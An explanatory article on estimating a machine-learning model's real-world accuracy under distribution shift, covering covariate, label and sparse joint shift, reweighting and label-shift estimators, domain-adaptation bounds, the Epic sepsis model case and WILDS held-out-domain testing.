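# Estimating how a model will perform in use from development data when the data distribution shifts

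## Predicting how a model will perform where it is used

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photo or a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Before release, its developers measure how often its predictions are right on examples whose correct answers, or labels, they already have. These examples are the development data. The model is then used on other inputs, such as photos from other cameras, records from other hospitals, or emails from three years later. These are the application data, and the model's expected accuracy on them (or its expected score on some other metric) is its application performance. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observe in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume the two kinds of data are alike. In practice they seldom are, so a good result on the development data can be a poor predictor of application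 performance.

Waiting for labels from the application is often too slow. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a lender who learns of a default months after making the loan, and a fraud that may surface only when a customer disputes the charge. By then the model has been making decisions for some time, so developers and buyers have reason to estimate its performance in the application beforehand, using the development data and whatever they know about the application.

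### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented case, a forecast of how well a model would perform in hospitals was wrong. Epic Systems, a software vendor that serves more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.

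Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. In a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts but would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

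Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the validation, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The two sides had measured different things, and Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Adjusting for the mix of patients would not have closed this part of the gap.

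Performance also depends on the hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model at four health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis throughout, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A buyer therefore can't assume that a figure from one hospital will hold at another. The researchers also tested Epic's second version, which each system had first tuned on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's internal tests at three sites. Epic's figures were much closer to the external results than they had been for the original model, but they understated the variation between sites. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

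### The task, and two others that resemble it

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) states the problem in a common form. The developer has a fixed model, labelled examples from development and unlabelled examples from the application, and wants to estimate the model's average score over the application. In other versions of the problem, the developer has no application data or has labels for a few of the application examples.

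Detecting a shift is easier than predicting how it will affect a model's performance. A statistical test can show that this month's inputs differ from last year's, which gives an engineer reason to investigate. But the test doesn't estimate the model's accuracy, and the size of the difference is a poor guide to how much performance has suffered. Leest and colleagues note that a failed database join can blank out a whole group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in refreshing one other column can badly degrade its performance.

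Retraining aims to produce a new model that performs better in the application, whereas estimating application performance takes the existing model as it is. The two tasks share some mathematics, which is why several of the ideas below first appeared in papers about training.

### Three ways for data to shift

A distribution assigns each possible pair of an input x and a label y its share of the data. Let P be the distribution of the development data and Q the distribution of the application data, and let p and q be the corresponding shares (or densities, where inputs vary continuously). Most papers call P the "source" and Q the "target". A loss function scores how wrong a prediction is. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes accuracy one minus the average loss.

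The share of any pair splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the share of label y among examples with input x, and p(x|y) is the share of input x among examples with label y. The kind of shift a developer faces depends on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), but the relation of label to input stays the same, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk for a person who smokes a given amount. Storkey points out that a model with the right risk for each habit needs no correction after the ban. Its average accuracy can still change, though, because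 more people may now fall into groups whose outcomes are easy or hard to predict.

Label shift means that the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class stay the same, so q(y) differs from p(y) but q(x|y) = p(x|y). In a flu outbreak, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that p(y|x) changes, since a cough is now more likely to mean flu. Covariate shift, which assumes that p(y|x) stays the same, therefore does not hold in this example. As a rule of thumb, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), label shift is a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Label shift and covariate shift can both hold in special cases, for instance when the input determines the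 label with certainty.

Under concept shift the relation of label to input itself changes, and q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, it scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. One possible reason is that people with the same demographics have different chances of a job in the two states. (Another is that Maryland simply has more of the people whose employment is hard to predict, which would be covariate shift.)

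Label shift usually changes p(y|x) too, but only in a restricted way that a developer can account for. Concept shift in general has no such restriction. Unlabelled inputs give no direct evidence of concept shift, so every estimate made without labels from the application depends on an assumption about how the data changed.

### Reweighting development data

Suppose a survey reaches one in ten city households and one in a hundred rural ones. A plain average of the answers gives city households far too much weight. Counting each rural answer ten times as heavily as a city one corrects this. Horvitz and Thompson published the general method in 1952, which divides each answer by the probability that the respondent entered the sample. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied the idea to fitting predictive models.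 He showed that when the chosen family of models cannot represent the truth exactly, the best weight in large samples is the density of the inputs where the model is used divided by their density in the development data.

The same ratio turns a development test into an estimate of application performance. Write L(x, y) for the model's loss on input x when the right answer is y. Its average over the application is a sum over all pairs (an integral, for continuous inputs):

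average loss over Q = Σ q(x) q(y|x) L(x, y)

Given covariate shift, p(y|x) can stand in for q(y|x):

= Σ q(x) p(y|x) L(x, y)

The next step multiplies and divides by p(x). This requires overlap, the condition that every kind of input found in the application also occurs in development, so that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is:

= Σ p(x) p(y|x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × L(x, y)

The first two factors are the development distribution P. Therefore:

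average loss over Q = average over P of (q(x)/p(x)) × L(x, y)

The ratio q(x)/p(x), called the density ratio or importance weight, is how much more common an input is in the application than in development. To use the identity, a developer multiplies the loss on each development example by its weight and averages the results. All the labels come from development, and only the weights depend on the application. The developer either knows the weights from the planned use or estimates them from unlabelled application data.

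Suppose a development set has 900 day photos, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 100 night photos, on which it is right 70% of the time. The model makes 45 errors on the day photos and 30 on the night photos, so its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If half the photos in the application are night photos, day photos fall from 90% of the data to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. Night photos rise from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 45 day errors then count as 25 and the 30 night errors as 150, for a total of 175 errors in 1,000 and an estimated accuracy of 82.5%. A shift can also raise the estimate. If the application had only day photos, the same method would give 95%.

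These weights depend only on the time of day, so they are right only if the night photos in the application resemble those in development. If the application's cameras have dirty lenses, the model might be right on only half of their night photos. Application performance would then be 72.5%, assuming the daytime figure holds, and the estimate of 82.5% would be ten points too high. Nothing in the development data would reveal this error. Lack of overlap can also make the estimate wrong. If the application includes photos taken in snow and the development set has none, there are no snow photos to weight up.

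Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved a version of the identity for cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. Their proof assumes that the density ratio is known and finite, but it holds for any model and any loss function, including one that only counts whether each prediction is right or wrong. In a simulation, they fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve, with development inputs centred on 1 and application inputs centred on 2, and used the cross-validation estimate to choose a tuning parameter. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average application error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version, close to the 0.069 they got by using the application error itself to choose the parameter. The error rose only slightly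 when they estimated the densities instead of taking them as given. However, the simulation had a single input variable, and density ratios are far harder to estimate for photos or text.

Leest and colleagues show that reweighting can give poor estimates when the change is not a covariate shift. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave, and they measured its performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses. In one scenario, the population actually contained more inactive users. Reweighting estimated the F1 score with an error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. In another, a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. Recorded activity fell here too, but many of the users recorded as inactive were active customers with no intention of leaving. The relationship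 between recorded activity and leaving had therefore changed since development, and reweighting had an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. A developer who looked only at the recorded activity could not have told the two cases apart.

### What the developer has to work with

The methods a developer can use depend on what data is available from the application so far. If a hospital is still considering whether to buy a sepsis model, there is none. The developer can still hold back whole hospitals or recent years from the development data and test on those as stand-ins for the new site, or simulate the conditions of use. Knowledge of the planned use also helps. In the photo example, the expected share of night photos was enough to set the weights before anyone had taken any application photos.

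Once the model has run silently at the hospital for a few weeks, the developer has patient records and model scores but few confirmed diagnoses. The developer can use this unlabelled data to compare the new patients with the old ones and estimate weights, or to examine the model's confidence in its predictions. Either way, the result depends on an assumption about the missing labels.

Later still, clinicians might review the charts of 200 randomly chosen patients and determine who had sepsis. This would give a direct but rough estimate of the model's accuracy, without assumptions about the kind of shift. If the model is right on 80% of the 200, the usual 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. That may be too wide to choose between two models, but it is narrow enough to detect a forecast that was 15 points too high.

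## What must be assumed about the shift

When a developer has no labels from the application, two reasonable assumptions about how the data changed can lead to quite different estimates.

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has flu (y = 1) from a single input, whether the patient has a cough (x = 1). The model is f(x) = x, so it predicts flu for exactly the patients who cough. In the development data, half the patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% cough, and of those without it, 30% do. The model is therefore right for 90% of patients with flu and 70% of patients without it, which gives an accuracy of 80%. A new clinic starts using the model. There, 80% of patients cough, compared with 60% in the development data, and the clinic has not yet tested anyone for flu.

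Under covariate shift, a patient with a cough is as likely to have flu as before. In development that chance was 75%, and a patient without a cough had an 87.5% chance of being free of flu. Application accuracy is then:

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.775

Under label shift, patients with flu are as likely to cough as before, and so are patients without it. If a share s of the new clinic's patients have flu, then:

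0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.8

This gives s = 5/6. The model is still right on 90% of flu patients and 70% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.7 × 1/6, or 86.7%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Cough, flu | Cough, no flu | No cough, flu | No cough, no flu | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 80% |
| New clinic, covariate shift | 600 | 200 | 25 | 175 | 77.5% |
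| New clinic, label shift | 750 | 50 | 83 | 117 | 86.7% |

Both rows for the new clinic have 800 patients with a cough, and that is all the clinic has observed. The covariate-shift row would be right if other doctors were sending the clinic their coughing patients, and the label-shift row if there were a flu outbreak. Records of another million untested patients would give a more precise estimate of the share with a cough, now put at 80%, but would not show which row is right. Without any assumption about the shift, any accuracy from 0 to 100% is compatible with what the clinic knows.

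### Why no method works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this difficulty is general. Suppose a developer knows exactly the development distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of application inputs q(x). The developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the application if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible q(y|x), the distribution of labels given inputs in the application.

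If only one q(y|x) is possible, it and q(x) together give the full application distribution, which determines the accuracy of any classifier.

For the other direction, suppose that two candidates for q(y|x) remain, and that they give different chances of label 1 for some of the inputs found in the application. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 on those inputs where the first candidate gives label 1 a higher chance than the second does, and 1 where it gives a lower chance. On each of these inputs the classifier is wrong more often under the first candidate, so its accuracy is lower under that candidate. The available data are the same under both candidates, so no method that uses only those data can estimate the accuracy correctly for both.

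No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. A method that is correct under covariate shift will return 77.5% for the flu model even during an outbreak. The result also means that estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding the best possible predictor, because anyone who knew q(y|x) could predict the most likely label for each input.

The classifier in the proof is chosen to fit the two candidates, so the problem may not arise for a particular classifier. If the flu model were right on 80% of patients with flu and 80% of those without, and the two classes were equally common in development, it would also be right on 80% of those who cough and 80% of those who don't, so both assumptions would give 80%. Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, and state that covariate shift and label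 shift give different errors there for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because with equal classes in development, a threshold midway between the curves has the same error under both shifts. The general result doesn't depend on the claim. Some estimators make use of such exceptions by relying partly on how the classifier behaves. Average thresholded confidence, from the same paper, does this with the model's confidence scores.

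### Estimating accuracy under label shift

Under label shift, the weight of a development example depends only on its class. Since q(x, y) = p(x|y) q(y) and p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y), the weight q(x, y)/p(x, y) simplifies to q(y)/p(y). The developer can estimate p(y) by counting labels in the development data. But q(y) is the share of each class among unlabelled examples, and Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, calls the task of estimating it "at first glance, quite puzzling".

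The solution is to use the model's own mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* introduced a method called black box shift estimation (BBSE), which has four steps:

1. On the development data, find the share of examples with each combination of prediction and true label. These shares form the confusion matrix, C.
2. On the application data, find the share of each prediction.
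3. Solve the equations C × (class weights) = (prediction shares).
4. Multiply each development loss by the weight of its class, and average.

For the flu model, with w₁ the weight for flu and w₀ the weight for no flu, the equations are:

0.45w₁ + 0.15w₀ = 0.8

0.05w₁ + 0.35w₀ = 0.2

They give w₁ = 5/3 and w₀ = 1/3. In 1,000 development patients, the 50 missed cases of flu then count as 83.3 and the 150 false alarms as 50. That makes 133.3 errors in 1,000, or an accuracy of 86.7%, as before.

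The model can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. If patients with and without flu coughed equally often, the share of patients who cough would not depend on the share who have flu, and the equations would have no unique solution. For many classes, *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives the general condition that the classes' input distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

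The equations can also show that the label shift assumption is false. If 95% of the new clinic's patients coughed, the flu share would come out at 108%. Under label shift, the share who cough must lie between 30% and 90%, so a figure outside that range by more than sampling error could explain rules out label shift. Covariate shift can't be checked this way, because it allows any input distribution that satisfies the overlap assumption.

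An older method starts from the model's predicted probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, adjust a classifier to new class shares without refitting it. Their procedure begins with the development shares. It scales each example's class probabilities by the ratio of the current shares to the development shares, rescales them to add up to one, and averages them over the application data to get new shares. It then repeats these steps until the shares settle. For the new clinic the estimated share of flu goes from 50% to 62.5%, 70.5% and 75.3%, and eventually reaches 83.3%. (The first step, 62.5%, is the share of flu that covariate shift would imply.)

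This procedure needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 75% of the patients to whom the model gives a 75% chance of flu should have it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that, with a suitable correction for calibration, the procedure has done better than confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons. Zhang's method, which updates the shares one example at a time, did better still on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

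Recent work has focused on sampling error. If the new clinic has seen only 200 patients, of whom 160 cough, the 95% margin on the share who cough is about 5.5 points. Solving for the share with flu divides this margin by 0.6, the difference between the two cough rates, which gives 9.2 points. The margin on accuracy is about 1.8 points, because the model's accuracy differs by only 20 points between the classes. These figures treat the development rates as exact. The error in the class shares would be much larger for a model that barely separates the classes.

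Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, put a confidence interval around every entry in the equations and then find the smallest and largest value of each class weight that fits all the intervals. Their intervals hold for finite samples and are never wider than those from an earlier method that solved the equations by elimination. They also tested a real shift, with driving images from Singapore as development data and images from Boston as application data. For each case they produced a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Even with the true class weights, the sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, so label shift probably did not hold. Sets that allowed for the whole range of plausible weights reached 90%, but only because their extra width offset part of the violation, and this protection shrinks as the samples grow.

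*Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) derives an estimator with the smallest variance attainable in large samples. The estimator averages a prediction over the unlabelled application data, then adds the prediction's average error on the development data after class weighting. It can estimate any average over the application, including accuracy. The paper tests it by counting plankton, with 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and 329,832 images from 2014 treated as unlabelled. The estimate was 39,152 plankton, with a 95% interval 433 wide. Plain class weighting gave an interval 578 wide, and prediction-powered inference, an earlier method that also corrects predictions with labelled data, gave one 8,466 wide. These intervals account only for sampling error. If plankton of the same class had looked different in 2014, even a narrow interval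 could miss the true count.

When the label is a quantity such as a temperature, the class weights become a curve, which is harder to estimate. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, give what they believe are the first explicit finite-sample error rates for that case.

### When the label and a few features change together

Often neither assumption fits. Suppose a company predicts which customers will leave, and over two years departures rise in some states and fall in others. The overall share of leavers has changed, but so has the relation between state and leaving. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, use this example to introduce sparse joint shift. The label and a few features may change together in any way, but the remaining features must keep the same distribution once the label and those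 few features are known. If S is the set of shifted features, with at most m members, the assumption is:

q(other features | features in S, y) = p(other features | features in S, y)

With no shifted features this is label shift. It also includes covariate shift when only a few features drive the change.

The developer doesn't need to know which features shifted. However, a shift in the wrong set of m features might explain the application inputs as well as a shift in the true set, yet imply different labels. Chen, Zaharia and Zou prove that this can't happen if the features outside both sets still distinguish the classes, in the sense of linear independence described above. The shift must therefore be sparse. If more than half the features may change, the true set and a wrong one can together cover every feature, leaving no stable features from which to infer the labels.

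Their estimator, SEES, looks for weights that depend on the label and at most m features, and that make the weighted development inputs as similar as possible to the application inputs. It then averages the development losses using these weights. SEES-d, the version for discrete features, tries every set of m features. For each set, it fits the weights by least squares so that the weighted development data reproduce how often combinations of features and model predictions occur in the application, and it keeps the set that fits best. SEES-c, the version for continuous features, builds the weights from simple functions chosen in advance and penalises using many features. In both versions, the chosen features also serve as an explanation of what changed.

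One experiment simulated a COVID-19 variant that affects older people more. In the development data, 40% of each age group tested positive. After the shift, 80% of the older group and 50% of the younger group did. The model's accuracy actually changed by 15.5 percentage points, and SEES-d estimated 16.7. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3, while KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, estimated 1.6. The researchers built this shift to satisfy the assumption behind SEES, so the experiment is better evidence of the error a wrong assumption can cause than of how SEES performs in practice. In further simulations of the same kind, the error of SEES fell as the samples grew, while the errors of the other two methods barely changed.

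They also tested real differences between states and between years, where sparse joint shift had not been imposed. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a model made of many small decision trees.

| Task | Shift between | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | States | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
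| Insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c had the lowest error each time, although on the insurance data SEES-d was no better than BBSE. The comparison omits the simplest baseline, assuming that accuracy stays the same, so it doesn't show how much a developer gains by making any adjustment. SEES's flexibility is a disadvantage under pure label shift, where it did slightly worse than BBSE. Its error also tended to grow as more features shifted.

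*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a narrower case, in which the chance of disease at each age may change but the symptoms of a given disease at a given age do not. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

### A bound with a term that needs labels

Another approach avoids naming the kind of shift and limits how far performance can move. The result comes from domain adaptation theory, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, state it in this form, for any model h in a chosen family:

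|error of h over Q − error of h over P| ≤ discrepancy + λ

Any two models from the family disagree on some fraction of development inputs and some fraction of application inputs. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models, and finding it requires no labels. The other term, λ, is the lowest joint error (development error plus application error) that any single model in the family can achieve.

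To prove this, let g be that best joint model. Wherever h is wrong in the application, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so the application error of h is at most the application error of g plus their rate of disagreement there. This rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in development by at most the discrepancy. In development they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their development errors. Adding these up shows that the application error of h is at most its development error plus the discrepancy plus λ. Swapping P and Q gives the limit in the other direction.

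For the flu model, the discrepancy is 0.2, the change in the share of patients who cough. Under covariate shift, the best joint model is the flu model itself, with errors of 0.2 and 0.225, so λ, their sum, is 0.425. The bound on the change in accuracy is therefore 62.5 points, but the actual change is 2.5. Under label shift, the bound is 53.3 points and the actual change is 6.7.

The bound is too loose here to serve as a forecast, and the clinic couldn't calculate it because λ depends on the application's labels. If flu at the new clinic struck exactly the patients who don't cough, the flu model would be wrong every time and λ would rise to 0.7, yet the clinic's unlabelled records would look the same as before. Amoukou and colleagues explicitly assume that some model does reasonably well on both distributions. If none does, they say, no reweighting method can be expected to give an accurate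 estimate.

Researchers often assume that λ is tiny. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case where this assumption was unsafe. A network was trained to represent images from two domains similarly, which should shrink the discrepancy, but the best joint error was much higher on its features than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network. A small measured difference between inputs is therefore weak evidence that performance will hold, particularly if someone has processed the inputs to make them similar. The discrepancy also depends on the family of models. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which changing the family drastically changes the value of a related measure for the same pair of datasets.

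### Choosing an assumption

The data rarely show which assumption about the shift is right, so the developer has to ask how the data arise. As a rule of thumb, label shift suits problems where the label causes the features. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the sentiment of a text as another such label, because the writer's opinion produces the words. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) associates covariate shift with features that cause the label, as smoking helps to cause lung cancer.

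The type of shift depends on how people enter the data as well as on what causes what. Flu causes coughs, but a clinic that selects patients for their coughs faces covariate shift, because selecting on x alone leaves the chance of flu among coughing patients unchanged. Label shift can also result from how people are selected. Saerens and colleagues mention case-control studies, in which researchers recruit set numbers of people with and without a disease. If both groups are otherwise typical of the patients the model will be used on, only the class shares need correcting. A developer who knows how the development data were collected may have better grounds for an assumption than any theory of the disease can provide.

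Many inputs include both causes and effects of the label. A hospital record contains age and smoking history, which affect the risk of disease, and temperature and blood tests, which the disease affects. If the disease has become more common in one age group, sparse joint shift describes the change better than covariate shift or label shift. All three assumptions can fail if the measurements change, as they did with the database fault at the music service. Before choosing a formula, a developer should check for new equipment, missing fields and changed definitions of the label.

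When more than one assumption remains plausible, it makes sense to report an estimate under each. The new clinic would report 77.5% under covariate shift and 86.7% under label shift. Both estimates meet a required accuracy of 75%, but only the second meets 85%, so with that requirement the decision depends on which assumption is chosen. The true accuracy could also fall outside the range between the two estimates if the shift is of another kind.

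The estimates also show which labels would be most useful. Among patients at the new clinic who don't cough, 12.5% have flu under covariate shift and 41.7% under label shift. If the clinic tested 50 of these patients at random, it should find about 6 cases under covariate shift and about 21 under label shift. Finding 35 would be strong evidence against both assumptions.

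## Testing on held-out domains and time periods

A developer who has no data from the application can still test how a model handles a new setting. Development data usually come from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras, regions or years, and researchers call the data from each source a domain. The developer excludes some domains from training and tests the model on them. The score estimates how the model will perform in a domain it has never seen.

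A random split puts examples from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so it estimates performance on new data from those hospitals rather than on data from other hospitals. It can also put nearly identical examples in both sets. For example, camera traps, which photograph wildlife when something moves, take pictures in short bursts, so a random split could train the model on one frame of an ocelot and test it on the next.

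*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten public datasets for studying changes of domain. The tasks range from finding tumours in tissue slides to completing Python code, and each dataset has fixed training, validation and test sets.

### How to build the test

The developer first has to decide what will be new in the application. Suppose the model's accuracy in domain d is a_d, and a share q_d of the application's examples comes from that domain. Application accuracy is then:

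Σ q_d a_d

Koh and colleagues distinguish two situations. Under subpopulation shift, every domain in the application also occurs in development, and only the domains' shares of the data change. The developer can measure the accuracy a_d on each domain without withholding any domain from training. If the application's shares are known, the developer can then estimate application accuracy, as with the day and night photos. Even if the shares are unknown, application accuracy can't fall below the lowest a_d, as long as each domain itself stays the same. Under domain generalization, the application's domains are all new. The developer can't measure a_d for them in advance and needs other domains as stand-ins.

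It is usually clear whether a model will face new domains or only ones already in the data. Ecologists keep installing new cameras and shops keep gaining new reviewers, so models for those uses must work in new domains. Demographic groups already appear in the data, though some are rare. Satellite images combine both situations, because the model will be used on images from future years that show continents already in the data.

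For new domains, the procedure is as follows:

1. Withhold the unit that will be new in use: hospitals for a model that will go to other hospitals, or years for a model that will stay where it is.
2. Divide whole domains among a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Use the validation domains for every choice about the model, including when to stop training.
4. Test once on the test domains, and record the score for each domain as well as the average.
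5. If there are only a few domains, rotate them so that each takes a turn in the test set.

Koh and colleagues randomly split the 323 cameras that took the wildlife photos into 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. Rotating which cameras are held out would train a different model each time, so it would estimate how well the training method does in new domains, which may differ from how well one finished model does.

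A developer can test on withheld domains without choosing between covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. If a withheld hospital stains its slides differently, sees sicker patients and defines the disease differently, all three differences affect the score. The developer does have to assume that the application differs from the training domains in much the same ways, and by about as much, as the withheld domains do.

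Choosing held-out domains at random suits an application that resembles another draw from the same population, such as new cameras in the same conservation programme. A developer who knows more about the application should hold out domains that share its features. If the model will be used in a small rural hospital with an old scanner, other small hospitals with old scanners are better test domains than a large teaching hospital. The split should also be one that could arise in practice. Koh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to train a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and test it at night, because any reasonable dataset for that purpose would include both day and night photos.

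The number of domains matters more than the number of examples. The WILDS tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has 85,054 test images, all from one hospital. If the images were independent, the sampling error on accuracy at that hospital would be about 0.3 percentage points. But testing at one hospital doesn't measure how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

The variation can be large, as in the wheat dataset, GlobalWheat. The model has to draw a box around each head of wheat in photos of fields, and the test set covers 21 sessions, each with its own place, time and camera. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 77% across sessions, with a mean of 49.6% and a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the sessions were independent draws, the 95% margin on the average for new sessions would be about 8 points, and the 95% range for a single new session would be roughly 15% to 85%. Several sessions share a site,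 so the true margins are probably wider. A company that will use the model in hundreds of fields can plan around the average, but the accuracy a farmer gets in a single field could be far from it.

### What the WILDS gaps compare

Koh and colleagues trained a standard model on each dataset and compared its score under the shift with a reference score. The table gives five of the ten results, in percent.

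| Dataset and task | Reference score | Score under shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumour in a tissue image, accuracy | 93.2 (familiar hospitals) | 70.3 (new hospital) | 22.9 |
| iWildCam: species in a photo, macro F1 | 47.0 (familiar cameras) | 31.0 (new cameras) | 16.0 |
| FMoW: land use in a satellite image, accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 (trained partly on later years) | 32.3 (trained only on earlier years) | 16.3 |
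| CivilComments: toxic comments, accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 (worst group) | 36.2 |
| Py150: next class or method name in code, accuracy | 75.4 (familiar repositories) | 67.9 (new repositories) | 7.5 |

Macro F1 is the F1 score calculated for each species and then averaged, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

The gaps measure different things for different datasets. For Camelyon17, iWildCam and Py150, the gap is the difference between a model's score on held-out domains and the same model's score on new data from familiar domains. Without a held-out-domain test, a developer would have reported the familiar-domain score, so the gap is the error of that forecast. However, it combines the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Koh and colleagues considered this a minor problem for iWildCam and Py150, because they had assigned many domains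 at random and could expect the two sets to be about equally hard.

When a model scores lower on a held-out domain, part of the drop may occur because the domain is harder for any model. A model trained to detect wheat heads in Europe scored 77.1% on European fields and 51.2% on fields in North America and Australia, but wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to separate. To isolate the effect of the shift, the researchers replaced some of the training images with half the images from each test session and tested on the other half. The new model scored 63.3% on that half, while the original scored 49.6%. Training on the new fields therefore recovered 13.7 of the 27.5 points between 77.1% and 49.6%. The remaining 13.8 points suggest that those fields are harder. This comparison may understate the effect of the shift, because the new model had to fit both sets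 of regions at once.

A smaller version of the experiment gave a similar result for tumours. The test hospital has ten slides, and adding one of them to the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the drop therefore came from the model's lack of experience with that hospital. The developer needs the score on the withheld hospital for a forecast, whatever the reason for the drop. Separating the two effects can later help the developer estimate how much the model might improve with labelled training data from the new site.

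The CivilComments gap is instead between average accuracy over all comments, about 92%, and accuracy on the worst group, 56%. Each group consists of either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. A gap like this can appear without any distribution shift, since some group will score below average in almost any dataset. If the application had the same mix of comments as the test set, accuracy would stay near 92%. The 56% is closer to the minimum described above, which would apply if the application consisted entirely of the hardest group.

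### How well one held-out set predicts another

Several WILDS datasets have two held-out sets, one for validation and one for testing. Using the validation score to forecast the test score gives a rough measure of the method's error. The table compares this forecast with one from familiar domains, using scores that Koh and colleagues report.

| Dataset and metric | Familiar domains | Validation domains | Test domains | Error, familiar | Error, validation |
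|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 14.6 |
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | 77.1 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 25.9 | 17.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 6.4 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 75.7 | 62.7 | 71.6 | 4.1 | 8.9 |

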